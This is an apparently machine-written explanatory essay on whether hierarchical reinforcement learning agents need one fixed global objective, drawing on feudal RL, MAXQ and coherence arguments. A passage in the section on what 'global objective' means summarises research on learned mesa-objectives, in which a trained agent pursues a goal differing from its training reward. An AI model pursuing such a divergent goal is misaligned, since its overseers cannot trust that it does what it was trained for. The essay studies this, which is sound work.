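# Does hierarchical reinforcement learning still depend on one global objective?

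## The question, and what is needed to answer it

Reinforcement learning trains a software agent by trial and error. The agent acts, the environment returns a number called the reward, and training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits a long task into shorter ones. A top-level controller chooses subgoals, and lower-level policies carry them out. The lower levels often earn a separate reward for reaching their subgoal, whether or not the whole task succeeds. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, explains that splitting a task can reduce hundreds of small steps to a handful of larger decisions, which makes both learning and planning more tractable.

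A two-person delivery business works similarly. The courier has the list of parcels and chooses the next stop. The driver knows only the current stop and earns a fixed fee for reaching it, regardless of whether the shops are still open or how much fuel is left for the afternoon. The van still completes a route that took planning by the evening.

One reading of this is that parts with only local goals can produce a long plan. The other is that the courier must have compared routes by some measure, perhaps the day's takings, and that this measure is a global objective one level up. Does the van's day depend on a single standard of success that stays the same from stop to stop?

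### Rewards, values and the Bellman equation

The basic terms come from the framework that *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) extended to hierarchies. A state is the agent's situation at one moment, here the van's position and the parcels on board. An action is a choice the agent can make in a state, and a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Later rewards count for less. With a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, a reward one step later counts γ times as much, a reward two steps later counts γ² times as much, and so on. The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from that state onwards.

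Suppose the van is at a crossroads. Turning left takes it in one step to a bakery, where the delivery earns 4. Turning right earns nothing and takes it to a bridge, and crossing the bridge takes one more step and leads to a pharmacy, where the delivery earns 10. Either delivery ends the shift. Let γ be 0.9. The bridge has a value of 10, since the next step earns 10 and ends the shift. At the crossroads, turning right is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and turning left is worth 4, so the best policy turns right and the crossroads has a value of 9. Under a policy that tosses a coin there, the crossroads has a value of only 6.5. If γ were 0.3, turning right would be worth 3, so the best policy would turn left.

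Each of those sums used only the next reward and the value of the next state. That is the content of the Bellman equation, which for the best policy reads:

V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ V(s′) ]

Here s is the current state, r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in that state, and s′ is the next state. When the next state is random, the equation uses the average of V over the possible next states instead of V(s′). Sutton and colleagues point out that the true value function is the only solution to these equations taken for all states together. An agent can therefore account correctly for distant consequences by keeping its value estimates for neighbouring states consistent.

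### One crossroads, two orders

In the courier example, the driver turns left at the crossroads if the current stop is the bakery and right if it is the pharmacy, even though the van is in the same place with the same parcels on board.

Sutton and colleagues describe how actions can depend on more than the present state when an agent uses options, which are subpolicies with rules for where they may start and when they stop. Even if each option and the policy that picks among them look only at the present state, the actions will usually also depend on which option is running. An action's context is the subtask or command in force when the action is taken, together with any larger subtask that contains it.

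Context affects what an agent earns. Suppose the van has one customer three blocks to the west and another three blocks to the east. A driver who tosses a coin once and sticks to the result arrives after three blocks, while one who tosses again at every block needs nine on average. Deng and Hanna (2026), in *Intra-Option Fitted Q-Evaluation*, call the resulting difference in earnings the option commitment gap. They prove that if a standard method of estimating a policy's earnings from recorded data leaves out the active option, it ends up wrong by exactly that gap, however much data it has. They correct this by adding the active option to the state. The state and the active option together are enough to predict how the agent will act.

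Including the order in force in the state creates a problem for this question, because an objective can then mention the order. "Reach the bakery when the order is the bakery, and the pharmacy when the order is the pharmacy" formally counts as one objective. A context-invariant objective must meet a stricter condition and rank outcomes the same way whatever subtask is active. We can't tell from the driver's two different turns whether the van has such an objective, since both turns might increase the day's takings.

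### What "global objective" can mean

The phrase "one global objective" is imprecise. In a feudal agent, a manager sets goals for a worker. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes each level as learning from local goals "rather than optimizing a single global objective". A reader could accept this description of how the levels learn and still think the manager has a global objective.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) provides the most useful vocabulary. The paper is about a single trained network, but its distinctions also apply to hierarchies.

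Their base objective is the criterion by which training selects the system. In a hierarchy, the relevant base objective is the reward the designer gives the top level, usually the reward for the whole task (the task reward). For the courier, it is the contract's payment for each parcel delivered by six o'clock.

Their mesa-objective is the criterion that the trained system itself uses to choose between options. The courier may have found over the months that short routes pay well, and may now pick the route with the lowest mileage. The courier's aim then differs from what the contract rewards, though nobody will notice until a long route pays better. A controller need not have such an aim. Hubinger and colleagues reserve the word "optimizer" for a system that searches through possibilities and scores them by a criterion it explicitly represents. A courier who follows a memorised table ("after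 the bakery, the pharmacy") does no such search.

Their behavioral objective is the one an ideal observer could recover from what the system does. Here the system is the courier and driver together, and the observer is a rival who follows the van for a month. Recovering the objective is harder than it would be with a single-level agent. *Policy Recognition in the Abstract Hidden Markov Model* (2011) describes an agent's actions as depending on its "current intermediate intentions" as well as on the state, so the rival has to guess the current stop before working out what the stops are for.

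Hubinger and colleagues use a maze to show how an agent's goal can differ from the reward it was trained on. Training rewards the agent for reaching a door, and every door in training happens to be red. The agent may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, and only testing it in a maze with blue doors and other red objects would show which. After training, the reward function plays no part in producing the agent's actions. So the task reward used to train the top of a hierarchy is good evidence of what the controller now pursues, but not proof.

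Nor does it settle much that an agent sets its own goals. In the design that Murphy (2026), in *A note on goal-based hierarchical RL*, sets out, the agent decides which goal to pursue and when to declare it finished. An internal reward, with a penalty for declaring success wrongly, teaches it to reach goals. The environment's reward governs which goals it learns to choose. The goals change constantly while the standard for choosing them stays put. (Whether the parts then add up to a good whole is a further matter: a driver can be excellent at reaching every stop while the day goes badly, which is roughly the gap between recursive and hierarchical optimality.)

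"Stays the same" also has two meanings. An objective can stay the same across the subtasks of one task, as when the courier judges the day by its takings whether the van is heading for the bakery or the pharmacy. It can also stay the same across tasks, as when the courier still judges the day by its takings after switching from parcels to passengers. An agent that gets a new reward function with each new job can keep the same objective throughout each job without keeping it from one job to the next. Evidence that a hierarchical agent keeps one objective throughout a maze is therefore weak evidence that it would keep that objective in other tasks.

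### A test for coherence

In one restricted case, there is a definite test of whether behaviour fits a single objective. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (Wentworth, 2024) explains it with a game. The player holds a whole number between 0 and 99 and has ten turns, and on each turn applies one of four operations to the number. Only the final number earns a reward.

From 23, the four operations lead to 23, 25, 22 and 70. Whatever the final numbers are worth, the value of holding 23 at turn five must equal the highest value of holding any of those numbers at turn six. This is the Bellman equation again, with no discounting and no reward along the way. If an agent chooses its moves from a stored list of values that breaks this rule, it is not maximising any ranking of final outcomes. We can check this rule without knowing the agent's goal, because the worth of the final numbers directly sets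 only the values at the last turn.

Many agents keep no such list, so Wentworth turns to behaviour alone and asks whether any consistent set of values could lie behind it. His failing case has three foods. A system that starts with a cookie always swaps it for a carrot when it could have kept the cookie. Starting with a carrot, it always swaps for a pizza, and starting with a pizza, it always swaps for a cookie. If it picks the more valuable option each time, the carrot must be worth more than the cookie, the pizza more than the carrot, and the cookie more than the pizza:

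value(cookie) > value(pizza) > value(carrot) > value(cookie)

The cookie would have to be worth more than itself, so no set of values fits the swaps unless all three foods have equal value and the system can break ties however it likes. In that case, the ranking doesn't explain any of the swaps. Here, behaviour is coherent if a single, non-trivial ranking of outcomes could explain it without contradiction.

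A hierarchy can produce this cycle even when each lower-level policy does its job well. Suppose the controller responds to a cookie with the order "fetch something healthy", to a carrot with "fetch something hot", and to a pizza with "fetch something sweet". Each lower-level policy has a consistent ranking for its own order, but the whole system fails the test. It would pass if "a cookie under the healthy order" and "a cookie under the sweet order" counted as different outcomes, so the description of an outcome has to leave out the active subtask.

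A follow-up post, *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024), turns the test into a proof for a predictable world, without needing a trader to exploit the agent. If every state can be reached from every other, a policy of always staying put fails, because each state would have to be the best one. The result also covers agents that are only approximately optimal, but not agents that are unsure which state they are in. This limits what the theorem can show about robots and other agents that see only part of their surroundings.

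### Why the objective has to be a restricted one

The test can distinguish between policies only because it rules out reward for anything except the final outcome. Without that rule, every policy would pass. The same follow-up post shows that any policy can be made optimal by rewarding whatever it does at each step, with a reward large enough to outweigh everything that comes later. This matters for hierarchies because subgoal rewards also come before the final outcome. Anyone who could choose those rewards after the fact, and count them as part of the global objective, could make every hierarchy pass.

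Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has made a broader version of this point, which *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) sets out before answering it. A creature that twitches on the ground perfectly maximises a utility function (a score for outcomes) that gives 1 if the creature does exactly what it in fact does, given the entire history of the world so far, and 0 otherwise. Hubinger and colleagues similarly observe that a bottle cap is perfect at behaving like a bottle cap. If objectives can be defined over whole histories, then everything has a global objective, and saying that a particular system has one is uninformative.

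Excluding whole histories, however, rules out some sensible goals. Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, considers a traveller who pays 50 dollars to go from San Francisco to San Jose, 50 more to go on to Berkeley, and 50 more to return to San Francisco. The traveller has wasted 150 dollars if only the final location matters, but may just like going round in circles. Similarly, an author might want at least one person to read a certain book in every year of the next thousand, and the state of the world at the end would not show whether that had happened.

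Ngo adds that the traveller never quite returns to the same state, being older and having new memories. To call two states the same, somebody has to decide which differences count, including a difference in the active subtask. Ngo has since said that he is no longer confident in the two definitions he used, though he stands by his general argument. The problem of deciding what counts as the same state remains even without those definitions.

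Grace replies to Shah that coherence constrains behaviour when combined with what goes on inside the agent. For example, two parked cars can look alike from the street when the couple in one are happy to sit and the couple in the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. The second car will probably move before long. Grace's reply is stronger for hierarchical agents than for most systems, because their designers often write down the subgoal rewards, which lets us inspect conflicts between levels.

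But Grace also concedes that a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays, and at ten on every other day, is not incoherent and faces no obvious inner pressure to change. An agent whose values vary by subtask instead of by day is likewise coherent by its own standards, without a context-invariant objective. An argument that capable agents become coherent would therefore also have to show that their standards stop varying with context.

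For the courier, an interesting global objective is one that somebody could write down before watching the van. It ranks the day's possible outcomes by measures such as parcels, hours and fuel, without referring to the order currently in effect or the van's exact movements.

The claim under test is that an agent can plan well over a long horizon only if it ranks outcomes by one non-trivial standard that stays the same whichever subtask is active. On this view, lower-level goals can change from one moment to the next, but only because something above them keeps choosing among them by that standard. Some writers on AI risk go further and expect a capable agent to have one fixed top-level goal that directs all its other abilities. *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?* (nostalgebraist, 2022) questions this assumption, and *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* (Ruthenis) defends it.

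## The feudal maze learner: obedience below, one goal at the top

*Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1992) models a learning agent on a feudal estate, where every lord has absolute power over those directly below and answers to the lord directly above. The agent has to find a goal square at an initially unknown location in a maze. The design is one of the earliest in hierarchical reinforcement learning and one of the strictest about withholding the task reward from the lower levels, so it is a good place to look for a long plan made of purely local goals.

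### Five orders and a table of values

The agent learns by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table with one number for each pair of state and action. The number, called a Q value, estimates how well things will go if the agent takes that action now and the best actions afterwards. After each step, the method moves the entry a little towards what the step revealed:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

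Here α is the size of the adjustment, and the bracket measures how far the entry is from satisfying the Bellman equation. In the maze, the values are path lengths, so the agent favours low ones. An agent with one such table and no hierarchy is called "flat".

Dayan and Hinton divided the maze into quarters, divided each quarter into quarters, and continued down to single squares. Each region has a manager, which gives orders to the managers of the four regions inside it. There are five possible orders: go North, South, East or West into a neighbouring region of the same size, or search for the goal inside the present region. Only the four moves exist at the bottom level, because a single square has nothing to search. The whole maze has no neighbouring regions, so the top manager is always under the order to search, though the orders it gives to the managers below it vary.

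A manager's table has an entry for each combination of the agent's rough location, the order the manager has received and the order it might give. Suppose the manager of one quarter has been ordered to go South. It compares the orders it could give by the estimated length of the path to either of the two smaller regions just across the southern border. If its order were "search here" and the agent were in the same place, it would use different entries and might send the agent the other way. The order it gives becomes part of the state one level down, and the process repeats at each level until the agent moves one square.

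The top manager needs only 20 values, one for each pairing of four quarters with five orders, while a flat table for a maze of 32 by 32 squares has 4,096.

### Paid for obeying

Dayan and Hinton's first principle is reward hiding. A manager rewards a sub-manager for carrying out its order, whether or not the order was useful. Suppose the goal lies to the north and the top manager orders a move South. The sub-manager earns its reward if the agent moves south, but earns nothing if the agent accidentally moves north and reaches the goal, even though that completes the task. This lets the lower levels learn to follow orders before the agent has ever found the goal. Some later designs relaxed the rule. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017), for example, lets the worker earn the environment's reward as well.

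Their other principle, information hiding, applies in both directions. A sub-manager has no access to the order its manager received, and a manager has no record of how its sub-managers carried out an order. The manager needs to know only whether they carried it out and at what cost.

A manager updates its value estimates only if every level below it did what it was told, because otherwise a good order that was carried out badly would look like a bad one. The agent also needs a time limit in case a manager orders something impossible, such as searching for the goal in a region that doesn't contain it.

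When an order conflicts with the task, the lower level follows the order. The manager that gave it learns to value that order less and gradually stops giving it. Dayan and Hinton describe a process of reward and selection that continues "until the whole system satisfies the goal of the highest level manager".

The paper ends by describing the rat's mind as "a hierarchy of little Skinners", after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who trained animals with rewards. Each trainer below the top has a trainer of its own, and the chain ends with the order to find the goal in this maze, so the hierarchy still has one global objective, although the image may suggest only a collection of local trainers. The lower levels don't need the global goal to learn, but the orders that survive are the ones that serve it. The goal also meets the condition for a context-invariant objective, because "reach this square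 in as few steps as possible" doesn't refer to the order in force.

Reward hiding has one exception, the order "search here". A sub-manager given this order earns its reward by finding the goal, so on the last stretch of a successful run its subgoal is the same as the task.

### Moving the goal

Dayan and Hinton compared their feudal agent with a flat Q-learner in a 32-by-32 maze, measuring the average number of steps each took to reach the goal from all possible test locations. The feudal agent learned more slowly at first because it wasted many moves on impossible orders and on searching regions that did not contain the goal. Later it learned much faster than the flat agent, because one high-level decision could send it to explore a distant part of the maze. Across mazes of different sizes, this advantage appeared sooner as the task became more complex. Dayan and Hinton made little effort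 to tune the learning settings and advised caution in interpreting the results.

Learning began at the bottom, as expected from the obedience rule. Once the lower levels were reliable, the top manager could learn quickly because it had few states to consider, and its choices then guided learning at the levels below.

Dayan and Hinton then moved the goal. The feudal agent was slow to stop searching the old place, but after that it explored efficiently because its lower levels could already carry out orders to move, including large moves that had never helped it reach the first goal. The flat agent's table covered only paths to the original goal. The feudal design requires every sub-manager to learn to carry out every order it might receive, useful or not. This extra learning is a drawback, but it helps when the goal moves, so they recommend the design for environments where the tasks can change.

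During the first task, the top manager ranks outcomes by their distance from one square, whatever orders the lower levels are following. After the goal moves, it has to learn a different ranking. The objective stays fixed within a task but can be replaced between tasks. Replacing it leaves the skills for moving around intact, but the lower levels have to relearn what to do under "search here", because what they learned concerned the old goal. These are better described as two objectives than as a single objective to "find the goal, wherever it is". Under that broader description, any agent that adapts to a new reward has kept its old objective, and knowing the objective would no longer help anyone predict where the agent will go.

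In *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Manenti and Iannelli (2025) ran a similar test with a manager and a worker in a small grid of rooms. The manager chooses a tile at regular intervals and earns a reward when the agent reaches a green tile. The worker earns a reward for reaching the tile the manager chose. After training, they moved the green tile to another room and let the manager explore again, while the worker always took the action with the highest value in its table. This agent settled on a policy after about 6,816 episodes, 21% fewer than the 8,620 needed by an agent that started from scratch, and earned more reward in the end.

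### What the hierarchy costs

The feudal agent mostly took the right routes through the maze, but at one square it went North although South would have been better. Dayan and Hinton attribute this to the way they divided the space. The detour is a mistake by the standard of the task, but someone inferring the agent's objective from its path alone might take it for a preference. They would need to know where the borders between regions run to see that it isn't one.

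Information hiding also has a drawback. Suppose a manager is ordered to go South and tells a sub-manager to go East first, because that is usually the way round a wall. If the agent is beside a gap in the wall, going straight through would serve the larger order better, but the sub-manager has no access to that order and would get no reward for going through. Dayan and Hinton acknowledge that a sub-manager could sometimes gain by bypassing its manager in this way. They accept the loss because a sub-manager with access to everything above it would face a problem as large as the whole maze, and the hierarchy would save nothing.

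Dayan and Hinton are more concerned that the higher levels have too little information about the agent's position. Q-learning assumes that a problem is Markovian, meaning that the present state and action are enough to predict what comes next. This holds for single squares but may fail for whole quarters of the maze. If a wall runs down the middle of a quarter, an agent on one side might reach the southern border in three steps and an agent on the other side in thirty, yet the top manager has a single value for both cases. Dayan and Hinton warn that this can make the problem insoluble, and they suggest switching to finer regions where it happens. A manager with one fixed goal can therefore still give the agent bad orders, because it can't distinguish between situations that differ in ways that matter for that goal.

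### Which optimum the proofs guarantee

It was long unclear whether feudal learning converges to a particular policy. Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, wrote that the feudal algorithm "does not converge to any well-defined optimal policy". Convergence is difficult because the levels learn at the same time. As a worker improves, the same order starts to produce different results, and the manager's earlier estimates go out of date.

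*Theoretical Remarks on Feudal Hierarchies and Reinforcement Learning* (Carvalho, Melo and Santos, 2023) proves that a feudal hierarchy can converge. It gives the manager and worker two linked problems. The manager chooses subgoals and receives whatever task reward comes in while the worker acts. The designer can give the worker any reward that leads it to the current subgoal, without considering the manager's longer plan. In the paper's example, an ant in a windy maze can only stand still or let the wind carry it. The manager picks a compass direction, and the worker gains 1 for every move in that direction and loses 1 for every move away from it, wherever the goal is.

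Carvalho and colleagues first prove that a small change in the worker's policy only slightly changes what each order leads to, so if the worker's policy settles, the manager's problem does too. They then show that Q-learning finds the correct values for a problem that changes in this way, provided the manager keeps trying every order in every state and its adjustments shrink at a suitable rate. The argument extends to any number of levels.

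The agent reaches what Dietterich calls a recursive optimum, in which each part does as well as it can by its own reward, given the parts below it. The worker ends with the best policy for its subgoal reward, and the manager with the best way of giving orders to that worker. This is weaker than hierarchical optimality, which means earning as much task reward as the hierarchy allows, because a different subgoal reward might have produced a worker with which the manager could earn more. Carvalho and colleagues note that the manager's learning would converge even if the worker settled on a poor policy. The manager would then learn the best way to direct that poor worker.

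AIhub's *Theoretical remarks on feudal hierarchies and reinforcement learning* (2024), a plain-language account of the proof, describes Q-learning as reaching the correct solution at all levels. That is true of each level's own problem, but the hierarchy as a whole may still be suboptimal. The manager in the proof sees the full state, so the proof doesn't address Dayan and Hinton's worry about managers that see only quarters.

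Manenti and Iannelli extend the guarantee to a worker whose problem depends in turn on the manager's policy. The worker learns in larger steps than the manager so that it can adapt to each change in the orders. They interpret the end point of learning as the equilibrium of a game between two players that may have different goals. Neither level can gain by changing only its own policy, and the manager, as the leader, gets the best result it can from a worker that maximises its own reward. The task reward determines which orders the manager gives, while the designer separately decides what counts as carrying them out.

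### Several workers under one manager

In the maze, only one sub-manager at each level is active at a time. Dayan later returned to the idea in *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Ahilan and Dayan, 2019), where several workers act at once, each a separate agent with its own observations. Only the top manager receives the task reward, so it faces what economists call the principal-agent problem, in which one party has to get another, with different rewards and often different information, to act on its behalf. The manager sends each worker a message, which a fixed rule turns into a reward. For example, a worker might receive more reward the closer it is to a red landmark.

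A small game shows why that helps. Two players each choose A or B, and both earn 1 only if their choices differ. Neither knows what the other will choose. Ahilan and Dayan make one player the manager, which can announce that the other, the worker, will earn 1 for choosing A. The worker now chooses A, because it earns 1 whatever the manager does, and the manager can safely choose B. The worker would still earn 1 if the manager also chose A, even though the pair would then fail at the task.

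Their main experiment has a speaker that sees the colour of the target landmark but can't move, and listeners that can move but don't know which landmark is their target. The speaker is the manager and gets more reward the closer the listeners are to their true targets, whereas each listener gets more reward the closer it is to the landmark the speaker named. For comparison, Ahilan and Dayan trained teams whose members all shared the task reward. In some of these teams the members were trained jointly, using every member's observations and actions, and in others they were trained separately. The table gives the average reward per episode at the end of training, where numbers closer to zero are better. The last column is for agents that simply go to the middle of the landmarks.

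| Listeners | Landmarks | Feudal | Shared reward, joint training | Shared reward, separate training | Going to the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −6.63 | −6.58 | −14.26 | −17.28 |
| 1 | 12 | −7.79 | −15.96 | −19.32 | −19.56 |
| 5 | 6 | −7.17 | −18.47 | −19.73 | −18.95 |
| 10 | 6 | −8.96 | −19.80 | −21.19 | −18.95 |

With one listener and three landmarks, joint training on a shared reward works as well as the hierarchy. With ten listeners, both kinds of shared-reward team do worse than agents that head for the middle, while the feudal team still gets most of the way to its landmarks.

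Separate rewards explain only part of the feudal team's advantage. Ahilan and Dayan also trained the workers for 10,000 episodes before the manager began to learn, and they made the manager keep each goal for eight steps. The feudal team still beat the others without the early worker training. But when the manager could change its goal at every step, the team did about as well as the jointly trained one. Repeating messages didn't help the jointly trained team, so the gain seems to come from combining local rewards with goals that last long enough to pursue.

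Whether it helps to hide the task reward from workers depends on the task. In Manenti and Iannelli's grid, giving the worker some of the task reward sped up learning. Marzi, Alippi and Cini (2025), in *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that doing so can greatly reduce returns. Their workers earn the manager's "advantage", the amount by which an outcome beats the manager's own estimate. The paper proves that this reward aligns each level with the overall task, assuming that each level learns while the others stay fixed and that later rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. The method was tested in a foraging game where ten agents can gather food for themselves or deliver it to prolong the game for everyone. When workers also earned the environment's reward, the average return on the hardest version fell from 1,168 to 381. On the easiest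 version it rose from 1,467 to 1,682, a difference within the spread between runs. The environment's reward in this game goes to individuals, so it may have drawn the workers towards gathering for themselves.

Ahilan and Dayan's workers also learned partly from outside rewards. In another of their experiments, three workers have to cover three green landmarks and ignore three blue ones, but only the manager can see the colours. Collisions reduce the workers' reward but not the manager's. The feudal team covered more than twice as many targets as the jointly trained team, with less than a quarter of the collisions. In a version with one faster worker and one distant target, the manager sent the faster worker to the distant target every time.

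The manager's reward depends only on covered targets, while the workers' rewards depend only on following orders and avoiding collisions. The collision penalty is the same under every order, so the team has two fixed standards, target coverage at the top and collision avoidance below. An observer would probably infer a single objective, covering the green landmarks without colliding, but no part of the team has that objective.

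## A two-room maze where good subtasks make a bad whole

The feudal design keeps the task reward away from the lower levels, while Dietterich's MAXQ method gives each lower level the part that comes in while that level is at work. Local goals can still cause trouble even when the lower levels receive task reward. Dietterich's own paper contains a two-room maze in which every subtask does its job as well as it can, yet the robot takes the wrong door or never arrives.

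### A taxi ride in four numbers

In MAXQ, a programmer first draws a task graph showing the subtasks and which others each one may call. Dietterich's example is a taxi on a five-by-five grid, with a passenger who wants to go from one of four marked places to another. The whole task, Root, calls Get to fetch the passenger and Put to deliver them. Both call Navigate, which drives the taxi to a given place by moving North, South, East or West. Each subtask runs until it meets its stopping condition. Every action gives a reward of −1, a delivery gives 20, and trying to pick up or put down the passenger in the wrong place gives −10.

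The programmer supplies this structure and the agent learns the policies. To compare its choices, a parent subtask i in state s splits the value of calling a child subtask a into two parts:

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

V(a, s) is the reward the agent expects while the child runs. The completion term, C(i, s, a), is the reward it expects from when the child ends until the parent ends. The child's V splits in the same way, and so on down to a single action.

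Suppose the taxi is one square south of the passenger, who wants to go to the blue place. The best policy makes one move, picks up the passenger, makes seven more moves and puts the passenger down. Those ten actions cost 10 and the delivery earns 20, so the ride is worth 10. MAXQ gets the same figure from four stored numbers:

- The move North costs 1, which gives −1.
- Completing Navigate after that move costs nothing, because the taxi has arrived, which gives 0.
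- Completing Get after Navigate takes one pickup, which gives −1.
- Completing Root after Get takes eight actions and earns the 20, which gives 12.

−1 + 0 − 1 + 12 = 10

Dietterich proves that a sum of this kind can represent the value of any policy the hierarchy allows.

### What a subtask earns

All four numbers are amounts of task reward. A MAXQ subtask learns from the task reward that arrives while it runs, so its objective already includes part of the global one. A Navigate policy that takes a detour, for example, loses task reward. The subtask also receives a subgoal reward when it stops, which Dietterich usually sets to 0 for stopping in a goal state and to a fixed penalty, such as −100, for stopping anywhere else.

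The subgoal rewards could still distort the levels above. If the −100 for a failed Get entered Root's estimates, Root would be maximising something other than the task reward. Dietterich's learning algorithm, MAXQ-Q, avoids this by storing two completion terms. One includes the subgoal reward and guides the subtask's own choices. The parent uses the other, which leaves the subgoal reward out. *Hierarchical Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Problems*, a 2016 paper that builds on MAXQ, describes the same separation, in which the subgoal reward shapes a subtask's policy but doesn't enter its value. Root compares its options by task reward alone, whether the taxi is fetching or delivering, so its objective is context-invariant.

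Passing value estimates up the hierarchy also helps. Dietterich reports that MAXQ does better than feudal learning on Dayan and Hinton's maze task. A feudal manager decides using only its own table, whereas a MAXQ parent also includes the values estimated by the levels below.

Inheriting the task reward can be awkward, though. Suppose the taxi has a fuel tank, and running out before the delivery carries a penalty of 20. Navigate can do nothing about fuel except drive to its assigned destination, so it should be able to ignore the fuel level. But the penalty arrives while Navigate is running, and a policy that ignores fuel can't predict it. Dietterich has the programmer decide how much of the global objective reaches each subtask by splitting the task reward by hand, assigning the penalty for each move to the single actions and the penalty for an empty tank to Root.

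### Two doors

MAXQ-Q, like the feudal learner in the proof by Carvalho and colleagues, converges to a recursive optimum, which may earn less task reward than the hierarchical optimum.

In Dietterich's maze, a robot starts somewhere in the left room and has to reach a goal in the right room. The wall between the rooms has an upper and a lower door. The robot can move North, South or East, and each move has a reward of −1. Root calls the subtask Exit until the robot has left the left room, then calls GotoGoal. Exit's subgoal reward is 0 at both doors, but the rest of the trip is worth −2 after the upper door and −6 after the lower one.

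Let d_U and d_L be the number of steps from the robot's square to the upper and lower doors. The whole trip is then worth:

by the upper door: −(d_U + 2)

by the lower door: −(d_L + 6)

The upper door is better whenever d_U + 2 is less than d_L + 6, which means whenever d_U < d_L + 4. Exit's reward stops at the door, so its policy compares only d_U with d_L and takes the lower door whenever d_L < d_U. The robot loses reward when both conditions hold:

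d_L < d_U < d_L + 4

For example, a robot two steps from the lower door and four from the upper one leaves by the lower door and earns −8 for the whole trip, when it would have earned −6 by the upper door. If the doors are equally near, Exit's reward is the same for both, and the robot chooses by an arbitrary tie-breaking rule. If it chooses the lower door, it earns 4 less for the whole trip than it would have by the upper door.

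The error arises because Exit's objective includes only the moves up to the door. The four extra moves beyond the lower door are included in GotoGoal's objective instead. Exit's policy is optimal for the real task reward up to the door, and the subgoal reward does not cause the error because it is zero at both doors.

The robot's behaviour is also coherent, in that it acts as if it had a single fixed objective, though a different one from Root's task reward. Suppose an observer guesses that each move carries a penalty of 1 in the left room and 0.1 in the right room. The lower route in the example then has a total penalty of 2.6, and the upper route 4.2. This guess correctly predicts the robot's door from every square where one door is nearer, without using the active subtask. An observer who trusted it would conclude that the robot dislikes the left room.

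The loss can also be much larger than a few steps. Dietterich imagines that the square just before the upper door carries a penalty of L, and that the programmer, wanting the robot to use that door anyway, attaches a subgoal penalty of 10L to the lower one. The rewards for the Exit subtask include the penalty of L, but the 10L penalty is larger, so the recursively optimal policy walks through the bad square. The programmer can make L arbitrarily large, so there is no limit to how much worse a recursive optimum can be than the hierarchical optimum.

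### The robot that never arrives

Dietterich found it easy to make mistakes when defining subtasks, and one of these mistakes is worse than choosing the wrong door. It can occur if the robot can also move West and the right-hand subtask counts as complete when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room. This definition seems natural because Exit also ends when the robot leaves its room.

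Suppose the robot has just come through the upper door. The goal is two moves away, so reaching it would earn the right-hand subtask −2. Stepping back into the left room takes one move, earns −1 and also counts as success, so the robot steps back. Root then calls Exit, whose policy steps through the door again, and the cycle repeats forever. The same happens from all but a few squares near the goal, because a door is nearly always closer than the goal.

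Without discounting, the robot has earned −n after n moves, and its total falls without limit. With a discount rate γ, the total is:

−1 − γ − γ² − … = −1 / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.9 that comes to −10. Walking straight to the goal would earn −1.9 from the upper door and about −4.7 from the lower one. Discounting makes the loop's loss finite, but any route that reaches the goal still scores higher because its penalties stop there.

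Dietterich's convergence theorem does not rule out the loop. For undiscounted tasks, it assumes that every fixed policy has some chance of finishing the task from any state, and the looping policy has none, so the theorem does not apply. For discounted tasks, it applies without that assumption and guarantees that the agent will learn the loop.

The loop resembles a money pump, the philosophers' standard illustration of circular preferences. In the example of the three foods, the agent pays a penny for each swap and ends up with the food it started with, three pennies poorer. The robot likewise returns to the same square after every lap, with its total reward 2 lower. But no trader is exploiting the robot, and neither subtask has circular preferences. Exit's policy always takes the shortest way out of the left room, the other policy always takes the shortest way to one of its stopping points,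 and the loop appears only when the two take turns.

The robot fails the coherence test, which we apply here to objectives that rank only where the robot ends up. At the upper doorway, the robot could reach the goal but keeps crossing back and forth instead, so the goal can't rank above the two squares on either side of the door. When placed beside the goal, the robot steps in, although it could have walked back to the door, so the goal can't rank below those squares either. The goal must therefore rank equal to them, but an equal ranking explains neither choice.

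Adding a fixed penalty of 1 per move hardly helps. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the goal would need a value of exactly −10, which is also the value of walking forever. Without discounting, no finite value for the goal would work.

The loop therefore rules out the task reward and every other objective that combines the robot's final position with a fixed penalty per move, unless that objective scores arriving and never arriving equally. It doesn't rule out an objective that rewards the crossings themselves, like that of Ngo's traveller who enjoys going round in circles. It also doesn't rule out an objective that refers to the current subtask, but such an objective is not context-invariant.

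### Why Root can't stop it

Root has the right objective and can estimate the loop's value correctly, but it can't use that estimate to avoid the loop. A subtask can run only in states where its stopping condition is false, which rules out Exit in the right room and the right-hand subtask in the left room. Root has only one subtask to call in each room, so every policy it could learn contains the loop.

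Roots without real choices also occur outside this maze. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) applies MAXQ to a simulated taxi on a map based on downtown Vancouver. The taxi's Root needed no learning because the stopping conditions of Get and Put already determined which of them should run. The taxi works well only because its designers defined the subtasks well.

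In the two-room maze, the top level has one fixed objective, but the system as a whole doesn't pursue it. This doesn't refute the claim that planning well over a long horizon requires a fixed standard, since the looping robot plans badly. It does mean that we can infer little about the behaviour of a whole hierarchy from a global reward at the top unless we also know what the top level can choose between.

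The fault is easy to fix once someone notices it. If only reaching the goal counts as success, and leaving the room earns the usual −100, then stepping back is worth −101 and the robot walks to the goal. The programmer makes this correction by looking at the whole task, which is not considered when the subtask is learned.

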